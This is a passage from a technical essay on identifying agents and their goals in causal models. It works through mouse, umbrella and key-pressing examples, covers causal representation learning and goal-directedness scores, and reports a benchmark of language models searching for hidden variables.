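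The condition about direct causes is necessary, as an example shows. A lamp lights up whenever a machine produces an odd number, and a coarse model records only whether the number is at least 2. At first the machine produces 0 and 3 equally often, so the lamp lights up for high numbers. The machine then changes to producing 1 70% of the time and 2 the rest, so the lamp lights up for low numbers. In the coarse model, the lamp's rule changes in response to the change in the machine, even though its wiring stays the same. The 2022 algorithms still wouldn't label the lamp a decision, because nothing in the model depends on the lamp, so no downstream effect could explain its response.

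The proposition supports only part of Kenton's claim, since mechanisms can respond to each other in a system with no agents, as the predicted clicks do. This also limits a use that Jørgensen and colleagues suggest, which is to assure people that two debating AI systems aren't secretly acting as one. Debaters whose training responds to each other don't satisfy the condition, so this assurance would need a stronger theorem.

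The proposition doesn't address the loss of agents. The agent that presses one of four keys to get an odd number is still a counterexample to Kenton's second claim when the coarse model meets the 2026 standard. Suppose the agent presses the lowest-numbered key when several are equally good. If each key shows its own number, the agent presses key 1.

The coarse model keeps the key but records only whether the number is high, meaning at least 2. If the experimenter's interventions always let odd keys show odd numbers and even keys show even ones, the agent presses 1 under all 16 assignments of high and low numbers to the keys. A coarse model in which key 1 is always pressed, unless an intervention forces a different key, therefore correctly predicts the effects of all these interventions. It is a strong mechanised abstraction but contains no non-trivial agent. In the detailed model, however,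 the agent adapts, because it would press 0 if the odd and even keys swapped numbers.

Of the three rules for choosing the number, only the one that hides the agent meets this standard. Suppose instead that high always means 3 and low always means 0, and the experimenter intervenes to make keys 2 and 3 give high numbers, as they already do. The agent now presses 2, although it pressed 1 when nobody intervened. The coarse model represents these as the same situation and can't give both answers, so this rule doesn't yield an abstraction. The rule that high always means 2 and low always means 1 fails too, because the agent then presses 0.

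This outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it broke ties by choosing the highest-numbered key, it would press 3 both when left alone and under the "3 or 0" rule. The coarse model would then be valid under that rule too, and would contain an agent that wants high numbers. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a model represents the agent's goal correctly.

The definition is more useful if the coarse model has to cover every detailed intervention. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign numbers to the four keys, and each of the 16 coarse settings corresponds to 16 of them. Assignments with the same coarse setting can lead the agent to press different keys, so no coarse model whose mechanisms depend only on which keys give high numbers can satisfy the definition. The experimenter can learn from this that "high or low" is too coarse for this agent, but only if they have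 a model that includes the exact numbers.

### A target missing from both models

Even when the detailed model includes the target, the coarse model can omit it and still count as an abstraction. For example, we can drop the cheese from the full mouse model, as the proof for the actor-critic system drops the critic. The smaller model fits the mouse's behaviour as long as the cheese distribution stays the same, so it is a strong mechanised abstraction. To reject it, the modeller must also require correct answers about moving the cheese, which requires knowing that the cheese might matter.

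If the cheese is missing from the detailed model too, the modeller can't even state that requirement. Someone could build a more detailed model of the mouse, with variables for its paws, muscles and nerves, and check that the model with the variable "wants the right-hand square" predicts the same results for every intervention on those variables. The two models could match perfectly even though neither includes the cheese.

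## The view that the variables can be learned from data

Causal abstraction can only compare variable sets that somebody has proposed. But a video of the mouse shows the cheese even if nobody thought to list it, so perhaps a program could find the variables in the video and pass them to the agent-finding algorithms. This would help most where people don't know what to list, as in the *Minecraft* world of coloured locations. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, make a similar case for studying how neural networks work internally. Researchers usually propose a simple causal model and test whether the network implements it. Testing many candidates takes a lot of work, and nobody can propose good ones for a network that solves a problem people don't understand, such as protein folding.

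### Causal representation learning

*Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) sets out a research programme for recovering causal variables from raw data such as pixels. In the usual setup, a few hidden variables V₁, …, Vₙ influence each other as in a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function f turns them into the recorded data, X = f(V). The learner sees only X and has to find both the causal graph of the hidden variables and an encoder, a function that turns X back into V.

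One dataset isn't enough to identify the variables, because many encoders fit it equally well. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then (V₁ + V₂)/√2 and (V₁ − V₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, so the learner can't tell from the data which pair is the original. Now suppose an intervention raises the variance of V₁ to 4, and the learner knows that each intervention changes how only one variable comes about. Both variables in the alternative pair now have variance 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6. No change to just one of them could produce this, so the learner can reject that pair.

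von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that:

- Each hidden variable is a real number, and the learner knows how many there are.
- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the recording determines the value of every hidden variable.
- The datasets share the same mixing function and causal model, apart from the interventions.
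- Each intervention changes one variable and removes all influence of that variable's causes.
- For every variable, there are two datasets from two different interventions on it.

There are also technical conditions, such as that influences along different paths don't exactly cancel. Any encoder h that fits all the datasets then satisfies, up to the order of the variables,

h(X) = (φ₁(V₁), …, φₙ(Vₙ))

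where each φ is a smooth, invertible function of a single variable. The learned graph also equals the true one once the variables are in matching order. The remaining ambiguity is therefore about the names and scales of the variables, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no interventional data could remove it.

The learner must be told which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, though not which variable that is. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each intervention targets a single variable, knowing which interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names. The assumption that the number of variables is known may be easier to relax. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023)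 gives conditions for recovering the hidden graph without that assumption, using at most one intervention per hidden variable.

The ambiguity of scale matters when the variable is a goal. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of V, and the encoder returns V + V³, as the theorem allows. If the agent can choose between V = 5 for certain and an even chance of V = 9 or V = 0, it takes the certain 5, because the gamble averages only 4.5. On the learned scale, the certain option scores 130 and the gamble averages 369, so an analyst who treated the learned variable as the agent's utility would predict the wrong choice. The analyst could correct this by fitting a utility function to the agent's choices, but the encoder doesn't supply one.

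When a target has been left out of the chosen variables, the most important assumption is that the recording determines every hidden variable. This can hold if a camera films both the mouse and the cheese, but not if the cheese is never in view. So these methods may find a variable that nobody named, but only if the sensors picked it up.

### Grouping raw states by their effects

Causal feature learning, which Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona developed from 2015, builds variables by grouping raw states. Two states go in the same group if setting the system to either one gives the same distribution of some chosen effect. If the chosen effect is heart disease, the method would put the two ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol in different groups, since their risks differ. Every group would then have an unambiguous effect on heart disease.

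The same idea could fix the model that recorded only whether the number on the screen was high. If a machine paid out for odd numbers and the experimenter chose the payout as the effect, the procedure would group 1 with 3 and 0 with 2. This separates odd from even numbers, which is the distinction the agent cares about. But if the experimenter chose the brightness of the screen as the effect, the groups could be quite different. To choose the effect well, the experimenter would need roughly the knowledge they lack, unless the effect is the agent's own behaviour.

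In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), Kinney and Watson argue that the procedure sometimes separates states without a practical reason and sometimes merges states that someone has a practical reason to distinguish. For example, it would put two treatments with risks of 10% and 10.1% in different groups even if the difference would never affect a doctor's decision. They therefore take utilities into account when grouping states. This makes sense when the utilities belong to the person who will use the variables, but grouping states by the utilities of the agent under study would assume what the experiment is supposed to find out.

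Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets (2021) also treats variables as groupings of states, but takes none as given. It starts with a finite set of possible states, and any way of dividing that set into groups counts as a variable. Some collections of variables work like coordinates, because choosing one group from each variable picks out exactly one state. Garrabrant calls the variables in such a collection factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

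For example, suppose it rains today with probability 30% and, independently, the weather changes overnight with probability 20%. Today's and tomorrow's weather are correlated, but the correlation doesn't show which comes first. Whether the weather changed is also a variable. It is independent of today's weather but not of tomorrow's, since the chance of a change is 37% if it rains tomorrow and 10% if it doesn't. Unless this pattern is a coincidence, today's weather comes first.

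Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches another idea of Garrabrant's, that agents are ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. Finite factored sets still require someone to supply the states. If no state distinguishes cheese on the left from cheese on the right, no grouping of states can represent where the cheese is.

### Hidden factors and controllable variables

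Saulus and colleagues assume that low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors, and they look for those factors. They prove that, under this assumption, the model containing only the factors is a causal abstraction of the low-level model.

To show that data can reveal the factors, they also assume that each factor has at least two anchors, one low-level variable that affects only that factor and another that only that factor affects. Suppose neurons a and b affect factor P, which affects neurons 1 and 2, while b and c affect factor Q, which affects neurons 2 and 3. Then a affects 1 and 2, c affects 2 and 3, and b affects all three. The effects of a and c reveal the two factors, and the effects of b are those of a and c combined. If a, b and c all affected both factors, they would all have the same effects, and nothing in the graph would show that there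 were two factors.

With anchors, the graph determines the factors up to their order. If each factor is also a linear function of the low-level variables, its values are determined up to a scaling constant and an additive constant. This ambiguity would matter little in the gamble example, although a negative scaling constant would reverse the agent's goal.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known factors. The average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one side of the mechanisms was linear, and 0.63 when neither was. The 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because deliberately mixing the factors together still gave scores between 0.58 and 0.70 in one set of experiments, where the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93.

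They also trained five small neural networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6, and extracted three factors from each network's 96 neurons. On a measure that can detect nonlinear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 on average for relevant concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. The score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The method may have missed the concept, or the networks may have used some other strategy. The theory also requires the true number of factors, which people are unlikely to know for a network they don't understand.

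A different approach starts from what actions can change. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, use the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing what happens after pressing a switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the property that the switch controls. In general, if an action affects only variable j, all the other variables cancel out of the ratio

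P(next image | image, action) / P(next image | image, no action)

The ratio therefore depends on how the action changes j, even though the learner receives only images. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that their method can recover every variable up to rescaling if each variable has some action that affects it and each action affects at most one learned variable. In three simple grid games, the method recovered the controllable variables from pixels better than the methods they compared it with.

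However, the things an agent can control may not be the things it wants. The mouse controls its position but not where the cheese is. It can get the cheese only by moving, so any action that affects whether it gets the cheese also affects its position. The guarantee therefore covers the mouse's position but not whether it gets the cheese. The list that made the mouse seem to want the right-hand square contained only its choice and its position.

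### Language models looking for missing variables

Scientists often find missing variables by guessing what might explain a strange result and then testing the guess. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They generated 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, such as ecology and chemical kinetics. In one, two populations each feed on a hidden resource that the other population depletes. They told the language model which signals it could measure and which inputs it could set, but not how many hidden quantities there were or how anything interacted.

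The language model chooses experiments within a fixed budget and writes a small program to describe the system, and separate software estimates the program's coefficients. The score depends only on the final program's predictions for experiments the model never saw, including new interventions, conditions outside the usual range and much longer runs. Nine language models each solved between 17 and 48 of the 80 systems. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 38.

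In most failed attempts, the model had enough data. In 268 of the 490 failures, the true equations would have passed the tests if the software had fitted their coefficients to the experiments the model had run. To measure how much the hidden quantities mattered, Ji and colleagues gave four of the models 18 systems again with every hidden quantity recorded and nothing else changed.

| Systems given to the four models | Attempts solved |
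|---|---|
| 18 systems with hidden quantities | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| The same systems with those quantities recorded | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| Systems that never had hidden quantities | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Recording the missing variables doubled the success rate, but most attempts still failed, so these systems must also be difficult in other ways. Finding the right number of hidden quantities didn't help. Across all nine models, about 12% of final programs succeeded whether the number was right (8 of 69) or wrong (11 of 93). The models also often included irrelevant variables. When some signals were uninformative, 115 of 127 final programs included at least one of them.

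The results also show that a program can predict well with the wrong variables. Of the 230 programs that passed the tests, 25 had a different number of hidden quantities from the true system. GPT-6 Astra solved one ecology system with a program that was wrong about which population depleted which resource. Such errors are acceptable if the aim is prediction, but a graph meant to show what an agent wants needs the right variables.

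### Why agents are a problem for these methods

Many methods of causal representation learning assume that causal mechanisms are independent. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) also makes a second common assumption, called sparse mechanism shift, that an intervention typically affects only a small part of the system. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses a strict version of the second assumption, in which each intervention changes the mechanism of a single variable.

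Agents break these assumptions. For example, the mouse changes its decision rule because the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a mechanism is not independent if it is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one. They expect problems with sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents during training.

This could mislead a learner. For example, suppose the cheese is at point C on a line and the mouse jumps to point A. The mouse can't see the cheese but knows its average location and aims there. Both points are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A learner watching a video might describe the scene by A and C, or by the midpoint (A + C)/2 and the gap A − C. The two variables are independent in both descriptions.

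When the average location of the cheese moves from 0 to 5 and the mouse adapts, the distributions of A and C both change. If the variables are instead the midpoint and the gap, only the midpoint's distribution changes, because the gap stays centred on 0. A learning method that assumes one change at a time will therefore favour the midpoint and the gap. The mouse cares about the gap, but neither variable is its decision.

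Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can identify the mechanisms that violate the independence assumption, so that people can apply methods based on independent mechanisms where that assumption holds. But Algorithm 1 needs a list of variables first, and here those methods are meant to supply the list.

### Results that allow several mechanisms to change

Some recent theorems don't require variables to be changed one at a time. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) allows one intervention to target several variables if the interventions are diverse enough. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows this even when the learner doesn't know which variables changed. Given enough diversity, it recovers the variables perfectly from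 interventions that remove the influence of a variable's causes. With softer interventions, it recovers each variable mixed with others that influence it. Both papers require the mixing function to be linear, which is a poor description of how a camera turns positions into pixels.

Ng and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing, soft interventions, unknown targets and several changes at once, but they restrict how the hidden variables influence each other, for example by requiring each to be a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. They also require the environments to differ in enough ways. For two variables with no arrow between them, this requires at least five environments. Roughly, the averages and spreads of the variables must change in four ways, none of which is a combination of the others.

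If the experimenter only ever moves the cheese, the mouse fails this condition, because the averages of A and C always move together. But the following five environments satisfy it, even though the mouse adapts in all of them:

| Environment | Average of both points | Spread of the mouse's jumps | Spread of the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese moved | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Steadier mouse | 0 | ½ | 1 |
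| Cheese placed more precisely | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Cheese moved and steadier mouse | 5 | ½ | 1 |

So a learner can sometimes recover the variables even when an agent adapts. The mechanisms don't have to change independently, as long as something varies besides the change the agent adapts to. In this example, the learner can recover A and C separately, each up to rescaling.

When there are arrows between the variables, the theorem leaves a further ambiguity, because each recovered variable may be mixed with its "surrounding parents". These are the direct causes of the variable that also directly cause everything it affects. If a variable affects nothing, all of its direct causes meet this condition, so the learner may mix it with any of them. This matters for goals because they are often variables that affect nothing.

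Suppose the mouse's position affects its reward and the learner returns the reward minus the position as one variable. The real reward is the sum of this learned variable and the position, so the position still affects the real reward even after the experimenter cuts it off from the learned variable. The mouse therefore still responds to changes in how its position comes about, and the agent-finding algorithms label the position a utility as well.

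The theorem also assumes that every variable can take any real value in every environment. An optimal agent may violate this assumption by always making the same choice, like the original mouse, which always goes right. The decision would then have no variation that the learner could use to recover it.

### Learning the variables before the agent adapts

For systems an experimenter can control, a simpler solution is to stop the agent from adapting while the learner looks for variables. The following two-stage procedure is new and doesn't appear in any of these papers. First, the experimenter freezes the policy, changes the environment in various ways and trains an encoder on the recordings. Then they freeze the encoder, let the policy adapt to each change and run the two agent-finding algorithms on the learned variables.

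A frozen policy doesn't count as an agent, which is an advantage in the first stage. If the mouse keeps jumping to points around 0 after the cheese moves to 5, only the distribution of C changes. In the other description, the midpoint moves to 2.5 and the gap to −5. A learning method that assumes one change at a time will now correctly choose A and C.

However, A and C alone aren't enough for the second stage. The mouse's jump has no recorded effect that the experimenter can cut, so the algorithms report no agent, as they did for the umbrella carrier when the list contained only the choice and the rain.

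Suppose the video also shows R, the amount of cheese the mouse eats, which depends partly on how close the mouse lands to the cheese and partly on chance. The experimenter can intervene on A by carrying the mouse, on C by moving the cheese, and on R by feeding the mouse a random amount by hand. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that all three variables can be recovered, up to order and scale, from data with two different interventions on each.

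Once the mouse can adapt, it responds to changes in how R depends on where it lands, and stops responding if that dependence is removed. The algorithms correctly label A a decision and R a utility. They label C a chance variable, because the mouse stops caring where the cheese is once R no longer depends on it.

R must include an element of chance because the theorem assumes that the hidden variables have a joint probability density, which they can't have if some of them exactly determine another. The theorem therefore can't recover a target such as "covered exactly when it rains" alongside the variables for being covered and for rain. For such targets, the second stage would need Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a utility as a function of the variables.

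In software, an experimenter can switch all learning off and back on without knowing in advance which part of the system is the agent. They still have to know what counts as learning. A language model with frozen weights can adapt to what it reads, so the experimenter would also have to keep information about the changes out of its prompt. This is a milder form of Carey's question about what counts as a policy.

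### Missing sensors, variables nobody can set, and people

The procedure doesn't help when the sensors don't record the target. Suppose the camera films only the mouse. While the policy is frozen, moving the cheese has no effect on the recording, so the learner finds only the mouse's position. It can reconstruct every frame perfectly, and nothing in the first stage indicates that a variable is missing. When the mouse is free to adapt, its jumps move from around 0 to around 5 although nothing else in the recording has changed. The encoder's variables can't explain this change because none of them represents the cheese's position.

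Adding sensors is a reasonable precaution and easier than adding variables, because a camera may record a target that nobody thought of. But the target also has to vary during the first stage. If the cheese stays in the same spot throughout, the learner may treat it as part of the background.

Other variables may appear in the recording but be impossible to set. An encoder computes a variable from pixels but doesn't provide a way to change that variable in the world. For example, editing the image of the cheese doesn't move the cheese. The agent-finding algorithms, however, need an experimenter who can set every variable and every mechanism.

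The first stage can partly meet this requirement, since it starts with actual changes to the environment. An experimenter with ten controls whose effects they don't understand can train the encoder, then turn each control and see which learned variable responds. The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also provides an action for each variable it finds. But a control that moves the cheese may not be able to stop the mouse's position from affecting how much it eats, and unless the experimenter can break that link, they can't tell whether the mouse values the position for its own sake. Simulations usually make this possible, although whoever wrote the simulation may already know most of the variables.

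People are the hardest case because nobody can freeze their policies. The closest substitute is a change that they don't know about or that is too brief for them to adapt to. For example, a shop could change how it restocks its shelves for a day, while its customers still follow their old habits. The researcher would need enough data from that day to learn the variables, and enough different changes to cover all of them. The more often the shop did this, the more likely its customers would be to notice and expect it. Some changes, such as a new tax, work only if people know about them.

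The theorem of Ng and colleagues may suit the study of people better than the two-stage procedure, since it tolerates adaptation. A researcher could compare many towns or years in which different things changed, without knowing exactly what changed. But the theorem requires more environments as the number of variables and connections grows. For a chain of three variables, one of its two conditions on variety requires nine environments and the other requires more. All the environments must also share the same mixing function and causal graph, and towns that differ in enough ways to satisfy the conditions on variety may also differ in which variables affect which.

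## Whether an agent's responses can reveal that a variable is missing

An agent responds to whatever affects its goal, so its behaviour may show that a variable is missing. For example, an experimenter with no camera on the cheese can still watch the mouse. The definitions in *Discovering Agents* imply three signs of a missing variable. Kenton and colleagues don't present them as tests for one, and the derivations here are new.

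### Three signs of an incomplete list

A decision rule that changes while the experimenter holds every recorded mechanism fixed suggests that a variable is missing. An optimal agent that breaks ties in a fixed way adopts one rule for each setting of the other mechanisms, so its rule can't change this way if the list of variables is complete. For example, if the floor is as slippery as before but the mouse starts going left instead of right, it must be responding to something that isn't on the list.

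If an agent responds differently under the same assignment of the listed variables, the experimenter can't tell what caused the difference. The cheese may have moved, or a cat may have settled near the right-hand square. The mouse may also have still been learning when the experiment began, in which case one of the assumptions is wrong and the list may be fine. Or a listed variable may be too coarse. The agent that wants odd numbers can press different keys under the same assignment of "high" and "low" because the exact numbers have changed.

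This sign appears only if the missing variable changes during the experiments. It doesn't appear if the missing variable lies between two recorded ones, because changes to the missing variable then show up in a recorded mechanism. This happens, for example, when the list leaves out only the mouse's position.

Another sign is a utility label on something that the decision can't affect. According to Lemma 3 in the paper, if a game meets the five assumptions, a terminal edge runs from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism only if the decision affects that utility. The umbrella carrier's graph labels the rain a utility even though no path leads from the umbrella to the rain, so either the list of variables is incomplete or one of the assumptions is false.

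A complete list of variables can produce the same label if the agent is mistaken about the world. For example, a gambler in a windowless casino might wrongly believe that the left lever of a machine pays better on rainy days and the right lever on dry ones. He pulls the left lever if he hears that the season is wet, and stops caring about the season if he learns that the levers do nothing. The algorithms label the rain a utility, although he wants only the payout, which is on the list.

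The last sign is a decision rule that responds to some mechanism but has no terminal edge coming into it. The umbrella carrier produced this result when the list contained only the choice and the rain. In Theorem 3, Kenton and colleagues prove that converting a mechanised causal graph into a game graph, and then back with their algorithm, returns the original graph if two conditions hold. The graph must come from a game that meets the five assumptions, and every mechanism that responds to another must have at least one terminal edge coming into it. The decision rule violates the second condition.

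A response without a terminal edge can have causes other than a missing variable, as with the recommender's predicted clicks and the bandit program that always starts with the left lever.

Taking the umbrella at the front door and locking it in a cupboard could narrow this down, because it cuts the choice off from all its effects, including unlisted ones. If the umbrella carrier knows about the cupboard and stops responding to the chance of rain, the choice must have had an unlisted effect that mattered. The badly designed bandit program would keep responding. But this experiment doesn't show which effect mattered, and many decisions have no single point where someone can block all their effects.

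The conversion in Theorem 3 also provides a check that needs no further experiments. The experimenter converts the mechanised graph into a game graph, converts it back and looks for differences. The arrow from the rain's mechanism to the umbrella carrier's rule disappears in the conversion back, whether or not being covered is on the list with the choice and the rain. The graph of the mouse without the cheese comes back unchanged.

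| Omission | What the experimenter can notice |
|---|---|
| Mouse without the cheese, and someone moves the cheese | The rule changes while the slipperiness stays fixed |
| Umbrella carrier, with being covered and the rain on the list | A utility label on the rain, which the choice can't affect |
| Umbrella carrier, with only the choice and the rain on the list | A response with no terminal edge |
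| Umbrella carrier who looks out of the window first | Nothing in the graph |
| Mouse without the cheese, and the cheese distribution never changes | Nothing |

### An omission that fits every experiment

Any method that relies on the mouse's responses fails on the mouse in the last row of the table. As before, p is the chance that the mouse doesn't slip, q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For a mouse that doesn't care about cheese but values the right square at 0.9 and the left at 0.1, the advantage is (2p − 1)(0.9 − 0.1). The two advantages are equal when q is 0.9, and as long as q stays at that value, no experiment on the choice or the position can distinguish the two mice.

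Varying q helps, but even then the choices reveal little. The four combinations of the two settings used for each variable fall into two groups:

| Mouse's policy | Settings that produce it | Advantage of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | p = 0.75, q = 0.9; or p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Left | p = 0.75, q = 0.1; or p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | −0.4 |

Someone who sees only that the mouse goes right can't tell whether it expects a reliable floor and cheese on the right, or a treacherous floor and cheese on the left. The mouse would also go right if p and q were both 0.51, even though its advantage from doing so would be only 0.0004. Its choice shows the sign of the product but not the size of either factor.

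An experimenter who knows p can work out whether q is above or below one half, but can't learn more about q by changing the ice, because whatever q is, the mouse switches direction when p passes one half. If the experimenter doesn't know what the mouse wants, even whether q is above or below one half is uncertain, since a mouse that avoids cheese and expects it on the left behaves like one that wants cheese and expects it on the right.

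### Scoring how well a goal fits

The umbrella carrier who looks out of the window also leaves no sign in the graph, but their choices fit badly with the reported goal of just being covered. The 2024 measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues can quantify this kind of misfit.

The measure compares an agent's behaviour with that of imaginary agents that pursue a proposed goal with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, an imaginary agent in situation s chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score for a proposed utility function is

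the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log(probability that the imaginary agent gives to the actual choice) − log(1/number of options)]

For a choice between two options, the score ranges from 0, when the goal predicts the choice no better than a coin toss, to log 2 (about 0.69). β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it.

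When nobody knows the utility function, the researcher proposes target variables, and the score is the highest that any utility function of those variables achieves. For the umbrella carrier who looks outside, the target variable might be whether the carrier is covered. A utility function of that variable alone gives the same prediction in rain and sunshine. If it rains half the time, the best such prediction is a coin toss, so the score is 0. If it rains 80% of the time, the score rises to 0.19, because predicting that the carrier usually takes the umbrella is then better than chance.

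MacDermott and colleagues warn that an agent with a goal may still get a misleadingly low score if nobody measured its real target, or if a variable is too coarse. They treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, not as a property of the agent alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related difficulty using the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Even if the mouse wants to be there, its behaviour can't show this.

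### Why a stand-in can score as well as the real target

A high score doesn't show that the researcher has found the real target either. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose that, once we know the values of some variables S, the decision D carries no further information about the target T. Then

score of D for T ≤ score of D for S

In the original mouse example, the position satisfies this condition because the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through where the mouse ends up. The position therefore always scores at least as high as the cheese. The proof assigns each value of S the average utility that results from it. For the mouse, this gives the right-hand square a utility of 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1, the values that made the two mice indistinguishable.

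The theorem doesn't cover every mediator. For the umbrella carrier who looks outside, being covered is a mediator. If it rains half the time, being covered scores 0, while the real target scores 0.69. Knowing that the person is covered isn't enough to tell whether they got what they wanted, because that also depends on the rain, and the decision carries information about the rain. MacDermott and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an agent may want a mediator to take different values in different circumstances.

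A mediator can even score higher than the real target. Suppose a mouse can go to any of three squares. Two of them always contain cheese, and the mouse always goes to the nearer of the two. The hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts that it will choose each of them half the time, which gives a score of log(½) − log(⅓), or 0.41. The hypothesis that it wants the particular square it goes to predicts every choice and scores log 3, or 1.10.

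MacDermott and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version, using both the true reward and a neural network that searched for the best-fitting utility function.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
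|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares, the invented goal scored almost twice as high as the true one. The policy always headed for the nearest squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better. (The search isn't guaranteed to find the best function, which probably explains why it scored lower than the true reward when there was only one goal square.)

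Comparing scores across environments would be a better test than comparing them within one. Suppose the cheese is mostly on the right in half the trials and mostly on the left in the other half, and the mouse knows which kind of trial it is in. Within each half, the position and the cheese both score 0.69. When the researcher combines the halves, the position's score falls to 0, because the mouse goes right half the time, while the cheese still scores 0.69. The researcher can see the position's score drop without knowing about the cheese.

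MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this sort of comparison, using interventions as the 2022 paper does, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. The comparison has the same limit as the first sign, since the score falls sharply only if the cheese distribution changes.

### When no listed feature explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. In one common version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher lists features of the situation and the program finds the weighted sum of those features that best explains the behaviour, even if the agent cares about none of them.

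Suppose the researcher gives the program two features of the umbrella carrier's situation, whether the person is covered and whether it is raining. The choice doesn't affect the rain, so the weight on rain cancels out. If it rains half the time, the best weight on being covered is zero, and the program gives both choices equal odds. But someone who notes that the person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains will predict every choice correctly.

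This suggests a general test. The researcher predicts the agent's choices in two ways, once using the best reward function over the listed features and once using the agent's past choices, with no assumption about goals. If the agent chooses at random, both predictions are poor. If the prediction from past choices is good but the one from the reward function is poor, the agent's behaviour has a pattern that the listed features don't explain.

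The gap might still come from a habit, a missing variable, a reward restricted to a weighted sum, or a reward on the wrong scale. MacDermott and colleagues point out that doubling the utilities in the standard model changes how well it predicts the same mouse's behavior. Their score avoids this problem by choosing the best β each time.

In the umbrella example, letting the utility depend jointly on being covered and on the rain raises the score to 0.69 and removes the gap. This is weaker evidence for the joint function than it seems, because being covered is the same as carrying the umbrella as long as the umbrella works perfectly. A suitable function of the two variables can then reproduce any fixed rule for when to carry it, including carrying it only in sunshine. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy scores perfectly for its own actions if the class of utility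 functions is flexible enough, so making the class more flexible also makes a missing variable harder to notice. To test the joint function properly, the researcher would have to change how the umbrella works and see whether the function still predicts the person's choices.

### What an adaptive agent reveals about its environment

If the agent's goal is known, its responses can reveal much more than a sign that a variable is missing. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a researcher can recover a causal model of the environment from the policies of an agent that adapts optimally to a large enough set of changes. The recovered model includes every variable that influences the utility, the arrows among those variables, and their probabilities.

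The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose there is no ice, so the mouse simply picks a square and gets the cheese if it is there. With probability α, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left, and otherwise leaves it where it would have been. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − α)q, and the mouse switches from right to left when this falls below one half. If it switches at α = 4/9, then

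q = 1/(2(1 − 4/9)) = 0.9

The experimenter has recovered the exact probability from the mouse's choices alone. If the mouse didn't always choose perfectly, the recovered probability would be approximate. Richens and Everitt prove that, when the agent's losses from imperfect choices are small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to those losses.

However, the theorem doesn't solve the problem of a missing variable, because it takes the variables as given. They must include all common causes, and the researcher must see how the agent responds to interventions on them. A researcher who doesn't know about the cheese has no α to vary. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, so it doesn't apply to the original mouse, whose choice affects its position. The calculation above works only because it removes the ice and scores the choice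 directly.

The researcher must also know the utility function. Suppose the mouse likes cheese on the left twice as much as cheese on the right. It then switches at α = 0.26, and an experimenter who assumes the mouse likes both equally concludes that q is 0.68. Nothing in the result indicates the mistake. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that behaviour can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

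Longer tasks reveal more about the probabilities of moving between states. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead to each state. This fits the mouse, which only needs to know which direction is better. For agents that can pursue many different goals with n steps in sequence, Levine reports that the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But these probabilities only cover states that the researcher has already listed.

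### Predicting an agent whose real target nobody recorded

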